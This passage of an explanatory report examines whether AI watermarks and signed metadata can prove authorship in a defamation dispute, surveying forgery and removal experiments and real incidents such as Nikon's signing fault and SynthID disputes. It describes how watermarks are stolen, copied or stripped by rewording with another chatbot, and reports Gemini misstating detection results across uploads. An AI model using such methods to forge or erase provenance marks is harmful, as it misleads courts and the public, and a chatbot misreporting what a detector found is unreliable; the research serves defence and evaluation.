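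Deleting "not", by contrast, shifts everything after it, so the altered block would usually no longer match its signature. But the checker searches the whole text for any sufficiently long stretch that passes, so the untouched paragraphs around the block could still produce a positive result. Someone could also get a positive result by copying several genuine paragraphs about the hospital and adding an accusation at the end. A positive result guarantees that part of the text is close to a genuine output, but the libel may be in another part. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that Hamming distance may not cover many of the ways people edit text, and they expect a version for insertions and deletions to be within reach.

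The proof also doesn't cover the last block of each marked stretch, because each block's signature is in the block after it. In a stretch of two blocks, the proof guarantees the origin of only the first.

The proof assumes that the attacker has realistic computing power and that the signatures and hashes are secure, which much of the internet also depends on. Hiding the signature in the text requires further assumptions. One version uses a secret checking key and relies on the difficulty of learning parity with noise, the problem of finding a hidden pattern from equations when some of the answers are wrong. The other version uses a public checking key, and its proof treats the hash function as if it were perfectly random. It also tolerates fewer changes, since the permitted share of altered positions shrinks as the blocks get longer. In both versions, the mark is detectable only if the model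 has enough freedom in its choice of words, but the protection against forgery doesn't depend on this.

Length may be the biggest practical obstacle. The theorem describes what happens as keys and blocks grow, but it gives no minimum length for a forum post. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* that a compact digital signature of standard strength takes at least 384 bits. The made-up paragraph in Every's explainer had eight free choices in 55 words. If each choice carried one bit, a signature would take about 2,600 words, plus more for the hash and the margin for errors. A model with more freedom would need fewer words, but the 300-word post about Calder is probably much too short.

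### Why the original wording would help a court

A judge could not tell from a positive detection whether the poster had changed a comma or reversed the meaning. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single measure of closeness could settle every dispute about attribution. They propose recoverability, which lets the checker reconstruct the model's original text so that a person can compare it with the posted version.

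Lin and colleagues prove that any property-preserving hash for Hamming distance lets a checker calculate exactly where an edited text differs from the original, as long as the two are close. The checker needs only the edited text and the original's hash, which is in the hidden message, so the provider doesn't have to log anyone's conversations.

Suppose the recovered passage reads "was not drunk" and the post reads "was very drunk". The provider could show the judge what its model wrote, and Calder would have good evidence that the poster changed it deliberately. If the recovered passage contained the accusation, the provider could hardly blame later editing. It would have to argue that someone told the model to copy the words or stole the key.

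The recovered text is useful only if a forger can't plant a false "original" for the court to find. Lin and colleagues therefore add a requirement called unforgeable recoverability, under which every passage the checker recovers must come from a genuine output that the attacker received and approximately copied. The checker still can't recover the original wording of the unsigned last block, so if the poster put the accusation there, the comparison wouldn't reveal the change.

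### Why pictures are harder

Counting changed positions works poorly for images, because saving a photograph at lower quality may change a large share of its pixels while it still looks the same. Fairoze and colleagues therefore designed a mark based on appearance. The software computes a short numerical description of how the picture looks, signs it, and hides the description and the signature in the pixels. A checker verifies the signature and tests whether the description still fits the picture.

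They proved that this would give a robust and unforgeable mark that anyone could check, provided that nobody could make two different-looking pictures produce similar descriptions. They tested whether existing software met that condition. One of the best programs scored 0.986 at telling altered copies from unrelated pictures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After an attacker changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, the score fell to 0.057, so the program was wrong almost every time. All the programs they tested were vulnerable. The theorem is still correct, but nobody can use it until software exists that meets its condition.

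Lin and colleagues argue that a property-preserving hash could replace the vulnerable component, but they concede that the versions suited to images may not be practical. For text, they get a measure of closeness that attackers can't fool, but it doesn't account for meaning.

For images, Ko and Kim (2026) combine a quick statistical test with a zero-knowledge proof in *PP-Mark*. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement is about how the software embedded the mark. A forged picture might pass the quick test, but it should fail the full check. Ko and Kim prove unforgeability under standard cryptographic assumptions, and the scheme resisted several kinds of forgery in experiments on two Stable Diffusion models.

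### Earlier disputes over marked files

In the 1990s, researchers proposed invisible watermarks as a way for owners of digital images to prove their rights. Craver, Memon and colleagues (1998), in *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques*, showed that watermarks alone could not settle some of these disputes, because a rival could construct a counterfeit mark. The rival had no need to remove the owner's watermark or copy it. They could work backwards from the published picture to a false original, and then both sides had a watermark to show the judge. This became known as the ambiguity attack, and it first appeared in an IBM research report, *Can Invisible Watermarks Resolve Rightful Ownerships?*

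Craver and his co-authors also proposed two systems that tied the watermark to a hash of the unmarked original. According to *Watermarking schemes provably secure against copy and ambiguity attacks*, other researchers later broke both.

AI watermarks have a similar weakness if the company can choose its key after seeing the text. It could try keys until one gave a high score, and then claim a text that its model never wrote. This is another reason for a company to publish a hash of each key when it first uses that key.

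Sellers of digital films and music can use fingerprinting, which gives each buyer a slightly different copy, to trace an illegal copy to the person who bought it. But the seller knows every buyer's copy and could have leaked one itself, so a match doesn't prove to a third party that the buyer was responsible. In 1996, cryptographers introduced asymmetric fingerprinting, in which only the buyer has the complete marked copy. A seller who finds that copy in circulation can prove whose it was, because the seller could not have made it. An early anonymous version required the accused buyer to take part in any trial. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi set out to remove this requirement in *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-repudiation*.

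An AI company that gives each customer a separate watermark key is in the same position as the seller before 1996. If it holds all the keys, it can write a text and mark it as any customer's. Asymmetric fingerprinting would be hard to adapt to this case because the company's computers generate the text, so they have the complete marked copy before the customer does.

### Where the proofs stop

All of these theorems assume that only the rightful holder has the private key, so they don't cover marks made with a stolen key.

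The definitions also assume that the key holder is honest, so they protect a provider against outsiders but don't protect Calder against the provider. The theorems about forgery would still hold if a company that wanted to disown its model's outputs published its own key anonymously and blamed a thief, or switched off the watermark for some customers or topics.

The text watermarks that Google and Anthropic use don't come with these proofs. SynthID-Text's guarantee about word probabilities concerns the quality of the writing, not forgery. An expert witness who cited an unforgeability theorem in Calder's case would first have to show that the provider used a scheme the theorem covers and implemented it with long enough keys and no software errors.

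## Experiments in forging marks

No one has proved that the text watermarks companies use today are unforgeable, so a provider that blames a forger for the post about Calder would have to rely on experiments. In a typical experiment, researchers add a watermark to a model that anyone can download, decide what access a forger would have, make forgeries with that access and count how many the detector accepts. The result depends heavily on what the forger could see and how strict the detector was. A detector that wrongly flags one unmarked text in a hundred is easier to fool than one that wrongly flags one in a million.

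### Learning a watermark from a model's answers

In 2024, Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* that an outsider without the key or the detector could learn to imitate a text watermark from ordinary queries. Their method collects answers from the marked model and estimates which words appear more often than in unmarked text. For less than $50 in queries, it could forge or remove watermarks that researchers had considered safe, with an average success rate above 80 percent.

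Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, tested this method again alongside another, De-Mark. They marked text from an open model with 8 billion parameters, using four versions of the green-list watermark, and made 100 forgeries of each version with each method. The detector was meant to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts as marked, but it flagged none in these runs. It accepted at most 1 percent of the forgeries made with the 2024 method, but 98 to 100 percent of those made with De-Mark.

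The 2024 method worked from a stored collection of 30,000 samples, while De-Mark needs live access to the marked model and to its scores for candidate next words. Each of these De-Mark runs took about 20,000 small queries. Chat websites show only the finished text, so an ordinary customer could not run De-Mark there in this form, although some interfaces for developers do return scores. Time is less of an obstacle, since a hundred forgeries took between 11 and 12 hours, or about seven minutes each, not counting preparation.

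Many of the forgeries were poor texts. De-Mark's success rate fell to between 47 and 64 percent when Li and colleagues also required each forgery to score at least 3 out of 5 from an automatic grader that compared it with a genuine output. The test also let the forger continue ordinary web text. Someone who wants to accuse a particular surgeon of a particular act has less freedom in choosing words, so the success rate for such a text could be lower. A provider's claim that the post about Calder was forged is somewhat stronger if the post is oddly worded and a little weaker if it reads naturally.

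In the same experiment, the detector found only 56 to 80 percent of the genuine marked texts in the De-Mark runs, so it accepted the forgeries more reliably than the real outputs. This undermines an argument Calder's lawyer might make, that a text with a very high watermark score must come from the real model. The forgeries probably did better because a model with this watermark still picks many unfavoured words that fit the sentence better, whereas a forger can choose favoured words at almost every opportunity.

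It is harder to say why the 2024 method failed so badly here after doing so well in its inventors' tests. Li and colleagues had adapted the original software to their own set-up and describe the forgery test as a limited feasibility check on one model and one kind of text. Their result therefore doesn't refute the method.

A forgery success rate from one set-up may not carry over to another, so an expert who cites that rate in court would have to show that the disputed system resembles the one tested.

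The rest of the MarkSec comparison tests the removal, rather than the forgery, of six watermarks, including SynthID-Text. Removal was much easier. Having another language model reword the text removed SynthID-Text's mark from 178 of the 192 passages where the detector had found it, and 170 of those 178 also passed the quality test. Someone who wants to hide where the attack on Calder came from therefore needs only a second chatbot, but someone who wants to frame the provider has to learn something about its watermark or start from a genuine output.

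### Traces of a forger at work

Forgers who learn a watermark from samples learn it incompletely. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2025), Thibaud Gloaguen and the three researchers behind the 2024 attack used this weakness to test for forgeries. If a phrase was common in the forger's samples, the forger probably knows which word the watermark favours next, but after a rare phrase the forger has to guess. The provider's software has the key, so it applies the watermark's rule equally well after any phrase. A mark that is stronger after common phrases than after rare ones therefore suggests a forgery. The researchers found such traces in the output of every learning-based method they examined, and their tests detected them with high probability.

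A positive result would help the provider in Calder's case far more than a general argument that forgery is possible, because it would be evidence that somebody forged this particular post. A negative result would help Calder, but less if the post is short, because a short post contains few rare phrases to compare. The test requires the key, so the provider or an expert with access to it would have to run it.

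The test works only against forgers who learned the pattern. A thief with the real key applies the rule perfectly and leaves no such trace, and neither does someone who deletes "not" from a genuine output. A forger who can query the marked model while writing may also have less to guess, and Li and colleagues did not check whether De-Mark's forgeries leave traces. Wang and colleagues object more generally that such tests measure how unusual a text looks and have no record from the time of writing for comparison.

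### Harmful changes to genuine text

A forger who alters a genuine output doesn't need to learn anything about the watermark. In *DualGuard*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how well nine existing watermarks, including the green list and SynthID-Text, reveal such changes. They inserted malicious content into marked news-style text from a small open model. With the threshold set to give 5 percent false alarms, the watermarks detected between 2 and 10 percent of the altered texts, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

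DualGuard, their own design, uses two watermark patterns. The software embeds the first while the model writes harmless text and switches to the second if the text turns malicious. The detector later looks for malicious content and checks which pattern accompanies it. A malicious passage should fit the second pattern if the model wrote it, and fit it much less well if somebody inserted it afterwards. In principle, this would show whether the accusation in Calder's case came from the model or from the poster, which might decide the case.

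On the same news-style text, DualGuard caught 35 percent of the altered texts with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and 82 percent with a rate of 10 percent. That is a large improvement, but a 10 percent false alarm rate is high for a court. If 100 of every 1,000 marked texts had been altered, a detector with that rate would correctly flag 82 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the other 900, so more than half of its alarms would be false. These figures also cover only the first step, detecting that a marked text has become malicious. Working out who made it malicious is a separate calculation with its own errors.

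DualGuard's software learned from examples to separate harmless text from malicious text. But a true accusation, such as a report that a surgeon operated while drunk, can use the same words as a false one, so no analysis of the wording can tell them apart.

### Learning the mark on a picture

Some image generators, much like language models, build their output from tokens, using a few hundred visual tokens per picture. A watermark can favour certain visual tokens just as the green list favours certain words. Fu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, compared how easily a forger could learn two such marks, the existing ClusterMark and their own CHORD. The forger had 500 marked images from each scheme and used them to alter 300 unmarked images. With the detectors set to flag 1 percent of unmarked images, 96.3 percent of the forgeries passed as ClusterMark images and 2.0 percent as CHORD images.

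The difference comes from how much a forger has to learn. The generator in the test has 16,384 visual tokens, but ClusterMark sorts them into 64 groups and treats all the tokens in a group alike. For each context, the forger therefore has to work out 64 yes-or-no choices instead of 16,384, and 500 images are enough for that. CHORD's list of favoured tokens changes gradually with the appearance of the part of the image just generated, so a forger who pools many images to estimate the list averages over many different lists.

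ClusterMark was very hard to remove in tests. Even an attacker who knew exactly how it grouped the tokens barely reduced the detector's ability to tell marked images from unmarked ones. So a company could truthfully describe a mark as robust even while outsiders forged it with little difficulty. A court that hears evidence about robustness should ask whether that evidence concerns removal or forgery.

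CHORD's 2.0 percent is six images out of 300, when about three would pass by chance. But Fu and colleagues were testing their own invention, on a small generator, against one method of forgery, and another forgery method might succeed more often.

### Copying the mark from one picture to another

Diffusion models, another common type of image generator, start from random noise and gradually refine it into a picture. Several watermarks hide their signal in the starting noise. Anyone with a similar model can estimate that noise from the finished picture and reuse it to make another picture that carries the same mark. The forger needs only one marked image and doesn't have to understand how the mark works.

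Wang and colleagues tested two of these marks, both undetectable in the sense described earlier, with detectors set to flag at most one unmarked image in a million. When the forger had the same image model as the owner, the detectors accepted 92 to 97 percent of newly generated forgeries and at least 99 percent of forgeries that added the mark to an existing photograph. When the forger had an older model from the same family, the detectors still accepted 69 to 87 percent of newly generated forgeries.

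An earlier defence, SemBind, ties the mark to the image's content. It lowered the acceptance rate for new pictures to between 17 and 61 percent when the forger had the owner's model. Wang and colleagues' own defence, Tripwire-WM, stores a description of the original picture inside the mark. It accepted less than 2 percent of new pictures in tests with everyday captions, and 11 to 13 percent with prompts written for image generators, which differed more from its training captions. It accepted none of the forgeries on photographs and at least 99 percent of genuine marked images.

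Tripwire-WM issues an alert for most of the forgeries it rejects, and an alert could support a provider's defence. It flagged 78 to 94 percent of the new pictures made with the owner's model and nearly all the marked photographs, but also up to 1 percent of genuine images. If people submitted 10,000 genuine images and ten forgeries, the detector might correctly flag nine forgeries and wrongly flag as many as 100 genuine images, so an alert alone would be weak evidence that a particular picture was forged.

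Cruder tests for forgery would be much worse in court. Wang and colleagues examined one that looks for unusual changes in the starting noise, and it labelled more than 95 percent of blurred genuine images as forgeries. A provider that relied on this test could disown almost any of its own images that a user had blurred.

The description that Tripwire-WM stores is also too coarse to distinguish one dog from another, though it can distinguish a dog from a cat. If the model drew an imaginary surgeon drinking in an operating theatre and a forger produced the same scene with Calder's face, the stored description might still match. In one set of tests, the detector accepted about 4 percent of the forgeries whose prompts were least similar to the original and about a quarter of those whose prompts were most similar.

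The defence also depends on the secrecy of the software that writes the descriptions. A forger with a copy could get 83 percent of forgeries accepted. An additional check stopped all of these, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether a forger who knew about that check could get around it.

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CSGuard*, report similar results for a wider range of marks. They forged the marks of six existing schemes using a different image model from the owner's, and 91 to 100 percent of the forgeries passed. Their own scheme, CSGuard, makes recovering the starting noise depend on a secret set of numbers. This reduced the forgeries' success rate to 28 percent, with the detector set to flag one unmarked image in ten billion.

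The protection largely disappeared when the forger and the owner used models from the same family, and 88 to 94 percent of the forgeries passed. Lai and colleagues added a second test to separate genuine images from forgeries, but it was right only about 80 percent of the time in these cases. A company that builds its product on a public image model would be particularly exposed, because a forger can download the same model. The exact percentages may be imprecise, because nearly all the forgery rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each comes from only a few dozen images. If the 28 percent was nine forgeries out of 32, the true rate could plausibly lie between 16 and 45 percent.

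The table lists the main results. The detector settings differ so much that a direct ranking of the schemes would be misleading.

| Test | What the forger had | False positive setting | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, MarkSec: green-list text, 2024 method | 30,000 stored samples | 1 in 100 | 0–1% |
| The same text mark, De-Mark method | About 20,000 queries and the model's word scores | 1 in 100 | 98–100%; 47–64% with acceptable quality |
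| Fu and colleagues: ClusterMark images | 500 marked images | 1 in 100 | 96.3% |
| The same test on CHORD images | 500 marked images | 1 in 100 | 2.0% |
| Wang and colleagues: two image marks without a defence | One marked image and the owner's model | 1 in a million | 92–97% of new pictures; 99–100% of photographs |
| The same marks with Tripwire-WM | One marked image and the owner's model | 1 in a million | 1–13% of new pictures; no photographs |
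| Lai and colleagues: six existing image marks | One marked image and a different model | Each scheme's own | 91–100% |
| CSGuard, main test | One marked image and a different model | 1 in 10 billion | 28% |
| CSGuard, related models | One marked image and a model from the same family | 1 in 10 billion | 88–94% |

### When a valid signature and a watermark disagree

None of these methods would produce a signature for the PDF letter about Calder. Collecting signed files, however many, doesn't help a forger find the private key. Researchers who experiment on signed metadata therefore look for false statements with valid signatures.

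A March 2026 study calls an image an "Integrity Clash" when its signature and watermark are both valid but contradict each other. For example, the signed statement might present a picture as a person's own work while the watermark identifies an AI model. The researchers built 3,500 test cases from 500 images without needing to break any cryptography.

A person who checks only the signature or only the watermark sees nothing wrong with such an image. The study's joint check compares the two results, and it caught every contradiction. The comparison is simple, but it requires both marks, so it can't be done if someone has removed the watermark or taken a screenshot that lacks the metadata.

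The joint check also can't show which of the two marks is misleading. The marks contradict each other when an AI picture carries a false signed statement, but also when a forger adds an AI watermark to a genuine, correctly signed photograph. Wang and colleagues' experiments show that the second case is realistic for some marks. A court would need other evidence, such as the original camera file or the provider's logs, to tell the two cases apart.

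Calder could apply the same idea to the letter. Suppose the signature shows that the provider's software produced the PDF, but the detector finds no watermark in its 300 words. Somebody may have typed the accusation and asked the chatbot only to convert it. The detector may also have missed the mark, which happens often enough in texts of this length that the first explanation would need further support.

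### Two ways for a mark to fail

An outsider can forge a statistical watermark without the key by learning or copying its pattern, so access records that show no break-in would not rule out forgery. Any evidence of forgery is more likely to be in the text or picture, for example in the uneven pattern left by a forger's guesses.

When signed metadata is misleading, the likely causes are a false statement, a misused signing system or a stolen key. In 2025, for instance, a fault in a Nikon camera let people obtain valid signatures for pictures that should not have had them. An investigator therefore has to examine the signing software, the certificate and the access records. An unsupported claim of forgery is less plausible for the signed letter than for the forum post, because the provider would have to explain how someone got its system to sign.

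If a forger learns a text watermark's pattern, the provider can change the key for new outputs. But forgeries made with the old pattern will still pass as long as the detector accepts the old key, which it must do to recognise older texts. A reliable record of when a disputed text first appeared would help, because a text with the old mark that appeared long after the change would be suspicious.

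### From the laboratory to a commercial system

The experiments can't show how often someone could forge the mark on the post about Calder. The forgery test in MarkSec covers only the green list, while Google and Anthropic use versions of SynthID-Text. If a company uses several keys, their patterns may also mix in a forger's samples and become harder to learn. A company can also limit the number of queries, withhold the model's word scores and watch for customers who send thousands of strange requests.

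Other differences favour the forger. A popular chatbot produces far more marked text than any experiment, and people post a lot of it online, where a forger can collect it without querying the chatbot. A determined forger can also spend months on one system. Researchers usually test a fixed set of methods, and a defence that stops all of them may fail against a method designed to defeat it.

Most of the image results come from researchers who were presenting their own defences. They have a reason to choose attacks that work well against older schemes and badly against theirs. The high success rates against undefended image marks are still fairly convincing, because two separate groups obtained them with different sets of marks. The low rates for the new defences have had less scrutiny.

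A provider could fill much of this gap by letting an independent expert try to forge the provider's watermark, with the same access an ordinary customer had when the post appeared. The expert could then report how many queries it took to forge a convincing 300-word accusation and whether the trace test would have detected the forgery. Without this experiment, the provider can show only that people have forged other marks under other conditions.

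## Errors, disputes and forgeries in deployed marking systems

Journalists, fact-checkers and one photographer have documented most of the known errors, disputes and forgeries in commercial marking systems. Nearly all of these cases involve pictures.

The largest system is Google's SynthID, a family of watermarks that includes the text method described earlier. Google announced it in August 2023 for a few customers of its image generator and extended it to text and video in May 2024. By May 2026, according to PPC Land, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. Other companies also use SynthID, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners. OpenAI added the watermark to its images in May 2026, alongside Content Credentials. According to Indicator, OpenAI also launched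 a web page where people can check whether its tools made a picture.

Until this autumn, most people could check for Google's mark only through the Gemini chatbot or Google's search tools. On 7 October, Google opened a separate website, SynthID Detector, to everyone (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). The site can recognise media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (The News International, *Google opens SynthID detector*, 2026), and Apple's models will follow "soon" (Romero, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, 2026). Google is also testing an automatic version with businesses such as Shutterstock, Snap and Canva (InfoQ, *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API*, 2026).

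The public website checks images, video and audio but not text, so Calder could use it to test a fake photograph of herself but not the forum post.

By early December, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models with a text watermark, including several it launched before the EU duty took effect. The watermark uses Anthropic's own key, so another company's detector can't find it. Claude also attaches Content Credentials to the image files it produces.

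### What providers say a detection proves

Anthropic says that a detected mark "is not fully conclusive" because someone may have used Claude only to proofread, translate, summarise or convert material from another source, or may have changed the content after Claude processed it. Anthropic does not mention forgery here or in its August announcement of the text watermark. If Calder sued Anthropic, the company could quote its warnings to argue that the poster, not Anthropic, made the accusation, but it would need other evidence to argue that somebody had forged the mark.

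Anthropic also says in that announcement that the watermark doesn't change who owns an output or who is legally responsible for it. A company can't settle a question of law, but the answer is reasonable in that a mark doesn't create a duty that the provider or the user would not otherwise have. A mark can still help prove a fact on which liability depends, such as which model wrote the post. Anthropic adds that nobody can trace the watermark to a person, an organisation or a particular chat, so Calder could not use it to find the poster.

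Google's wording varies. When the public website finds a mark in a Google picture, it displays "SynthID was detected: This media was made with Google AI", as GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) shows. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* is more cautious and says that SynthID can verify whether Google's tools created or edited a file.

Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* describes two pictures that Google's image search labelled "made with Google AI". According to Google, the mark meant only that its AI had processed, edited or created them. A genuine photograph from which someone had removed a lamp post with a Google tool might therefore get the same label as an entirely invented scene. A judge who saw only a screenshot of the search result would probably assume that the whole scene was invented.

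The law firm Holland & Hart similarly writes that a watermark detected in a court filing does not establish who developed an argument, did the research or exercised legal judgment.

Fact-checkers use watermarks to connect a picture with a particular company. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) attributes a false picture of the British home secretary to OpenAI's tools on the basis of a SynthID watermark. Google invented SynthID, but OpenAI's software made the picture. Google and five partners use SynthID, so a result of only "SynthID detected" leaves six possible defendants. The detector also has to identify whose version of the mark it found.

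### Marks on pictures that should not have had them

The clearest forgery in a deployed system involved signed metadata. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs with Content Credentials. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would also sign a picture taken with a different camera that had no certificate. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture.

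Horshack got the camera's software to sign something it should have rejected, so a false statement carried a mathematically correct signature. According to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, Horshack did not steal a key or break any cryptography to do this.

Later that month Nikon emailed its registered users to say it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. In the email, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, Nikon told users that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This applied to honest photographs as well as forged ones. Nobody disputes these facts, and Horshack said Nikon had done everything it could.

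The withdrawal did not take effect everywhere. Cameras that already had a certificate could go on signing until their owners reconnected them to Nikon's online service. By default, the available checking tools also did not check whether a certificate had been withdrawn, so they still accepted Horshack's pictures. When he turned that check on, the tools rejected the pictures. Two honest experts could therefore have tested the same file on the same day and given a court opposite answers. An expert report on signed metadata should state which tool and settings the expert used.

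If the provider's signing service had a fault like Nikon's when somebody signed Calder's PDF letter, the valid signature would be much weaker evidence against the provider. But an outsider had demonstrated Nikon's specific fault, and Nikon withdrew its support from all the affected pictures, even though this inconvenienced its customers. The provider would be much less convincing if it discovered a fault only after Calder sued and disowned only her letter.

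A similar claim about SynthID remains unproven. In April 2026, a software developer with the username Aloshdenny claimed to be able to remove the watermark from images and insert it into others. The developer had used 200 images from Gemini and had no inside access to Google's systems. Weatherbed, who reported the claim for The Verge in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, had not tried the software and could not say how well it worked. She thought an unskilled person could not yet download a tool to add or remove the mark. The developer admitted that the method could confuse the detector but not delete the watermark completely.

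A Google spokesperson denied the claim, calling SynthID robust and saying it was incorrect that the tool "can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." That statement is about removal, but framing Google would require inserting the mark. The word "systematically" also allows for occasional success. Weatherbed reports that Google rejected the claim more generally, but neither side gives a success rate for insertion in the report.

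The claim is plausible. In the laboratory tests described earlier, forgers needed between one and 500 marked images to copy a watermark, though those watermarks were research designs. On the present evidence, a lawyer could say that one person claims to have forged SynthID's image mark and that Google disagrees. Google would also find it awkward to plead forgery itself, because it would have to explain to the court why a watermark it had publicly defended as robust could appear on a stranger's picture.

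Google's public detector has made it easier to test a developer's claim to be able to insert the mark. The developer could publish an unmarked photograph and an altered copy, and anyone could upload both to Google's website. But a forger could also use the website to test attempts until one passes.

### Wrong answers about a mark

A website or chatbot puts a detector's result into words before anyone reads it. In Gemini, a language model does this. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini checks for the watermark and uses "its own reasoning" to write its reply. The reply can therefore be wrong even if the watermark and the detector both work perfectly.

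Gemini seems to have mixed up its results for different files in July 2026, according to *Warning*, Schenk's article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. Schenk made a picture and a video with Gemini, then took a real photograph and recorded a real video for comparison. In each of four chats, he uploaded one AI file and one real file, varying the order. Each time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when he asked about the second. It identified a real photograph as AI-generated after an AI picture, and an AI picture as unmarked after a real photograph. Several colleagues saw the same pattern with other files.

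On 16 July, Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this. Because the answer depended on the order of the uploads, the fault was almost certainly in how the chatbot handled the results and not in the watermark. The fix does not correct evidence already collected. If someone tested several files in one chat before the fix, only the answer about the first is of much use, and a screenshot of the last answer would not show the problem.

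An earlier dispute is harder to explain. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture on X that showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour before, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene, but with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes what happened when its reporters asked Gemini to check for SynthID:

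- In the first check, Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably made or altered the White House picture and a cropped copy of it. It said that Noem's version appeared to be the original. The Intercept published this result.
- In the second check, a few hours later, Gemini did not mention SynthID and called the White House picture an authentic photograph. It also described Levy Armstrong as stoic, although she was crying in the picture.
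- In the third check, less than an hour after the second, Gemini said that SynthID had found the picture was not made with Google AI.

Nobody disputes that someone altered the picture. Levy Armstrong's lawyer was at the arrest and said she had not cried, and the White House called the picture a meme. But whether that person used Google's tools is still unknown, and this would be a central question if Levy Armstrong sued Google.

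The Intercept could not tell whether the first check had found a watermark that wasn't there or the third had missed a real one. The chatbot may instead have misstated the detector's result, since its second answer shows that it could make serious errors. The fault that Schenk later found does not obviously explain the first check, because Gemini gave different answers about pictures in the same chat.

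Google said nobody there could reproduce the first result, and asked for the exact wording of the question. The Intercept had not kept it, but supplied the files and enough details for Google to search its logs. Google gave no explanation. As in Calder's case, the company whose product was in question held the records most likely to settle the matter. Anyone planning to rely on a detection should save the original file, the exact question, the complete answer and the time of the check.

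The separate website should remove one source of error if it displays the detector's result directly. But on 21 October, two weeks after Google opened the site, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's SynthID detector had flagged five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the pictures said the flags were wrong. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

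A politician has an obvious reason to deny using AI, but Full Fact described the pictures as apparently real, and Google's decision to change the tool suggests that the complaints had some substance. The tool's result has at least three possible explanations. The detector may have found a pattern by chance in unmarked pictures, which would be a false positive in the strict sense. An app may have used Google's AI for a small correction without the poster noticing, in which case the mark was genuine and the word "edited" was accurate. Or the detector may have measured the signal correctly and the tool reported it wrongly.

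These explanations have different consequences in court. A false positive would cast doubt on other detections made with the same threshold. An unnoticed edit would cast doubt only on the conclusion people drew from the mark, and rerunning the check could fix a reporting fault. Google's update to the tool does not show which explanation is right, because an update could change the threshold, the wording or the reporting.

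A national fact-checking organisation took an interest in the politicians' pictures, and Google responded. A little-known photographer who lost a competition because of the same message might find it much harder to get an answer.

### A false picture that the watermark exposed

The watermark has also worked as intended. In July 2026, a picture spread on Reddit and X that showed the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, distressed and covered in tubes. Many people were ready to believe it because McConnell had gone to hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had rarely appeared in public since. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture and concluded that it was AI-generated.

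According to TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the watermark survived when people took screenshots of the picture and reposted them. The first screenshot would have removed any signed metadata. Finding the watermark was enough to correct the false picture quickly, because it hardly mattered who had made it or why. A claim for damages would have required more evidence, including the identity of the person who wrote the prompt.

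Snopes made its finding several days before Google confirmed the fix to Gemini. If Snopes used Gemini, a careful lawyer would ask whether McConnell's picture was the first file in that chat.

eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) calls the case an unusual real-world demonstration of how invisible signals could help people verify suspicious pictures. But one success does not show how often SynthID survives a screenshot, and Google's help page warns that the detector may miss the mark after many alterations.

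### Why these cases do not give an error rate

Google receives a million verification requests a day, according to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. At that volume, a detector that gave one wrong answer in 10,000 would make about 100 mistakes a day, or more than 36,000 a year. Journalists have reported a handful of mistakes, which could have been made by an excellent detector or by a rather poor one whose mistakes mostly go unnoticed.

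The reported cases are not a random sample either, because reporters check pictures of senators, ministers and well-known activists, and they write about surprising results. Calculating a false positive rate requires knowing how many unmarked files people submitted and how many of those the detector flagged. Google can count the submissions, but it can't tell from the detector alone which flagged files were unmarked.

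Forgeries are even harder to count, because a detector gives the same result for a successful forgery as for a genuine mark. The Nikon forgery became public because Horshack announced it. Suppose someone made a fake hospital picture with a model that doesn't watermark its output, then added Google's watermark. A fact-checker would find the mark and correctly report that the picture was AI-generated. People would blame Google for making it and would have little reason to ask whether the mark was genuine.

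An independent auditor could get a better estimate of how many flagged files are forgeries by taking 1,000 of them at random and tracing each one to the provider's records. If none were forged, the auditor could be about 95 percent confident that the true share was below 0.3 percent. This would require the provider to have kept records of what its models produced, and many providers have good reasons not to. The result would also apply only to the period and type of content sampled.

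No confirmed case has turned up of someone forging a mark to frame an AI provider. Horshack's is the only confirmed forgery among these cases. He made it to expose a fault in a camera, and a caption on the pug picture named the camera that had signed it. Aloshdenny's unconfirmed claim comes closest to the kind of attack a provider would fear. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such framing is rare, since fact-checkers usually look for fake pictures, not fake marks.

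Calder's lawyer could still argue that a provider claiming forgery has no confirmed example of it outside a laboratory, and the court might reasonably expect specific evidence about this post. But the argument is weaker for text, because all six disputes and successes described here involve images or video. Anthropic began marking Claude's text only in August, and few people can check a text for a mark, let alone discover that somebody forged it.

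## Statutes on who must prove a denied electronic signature

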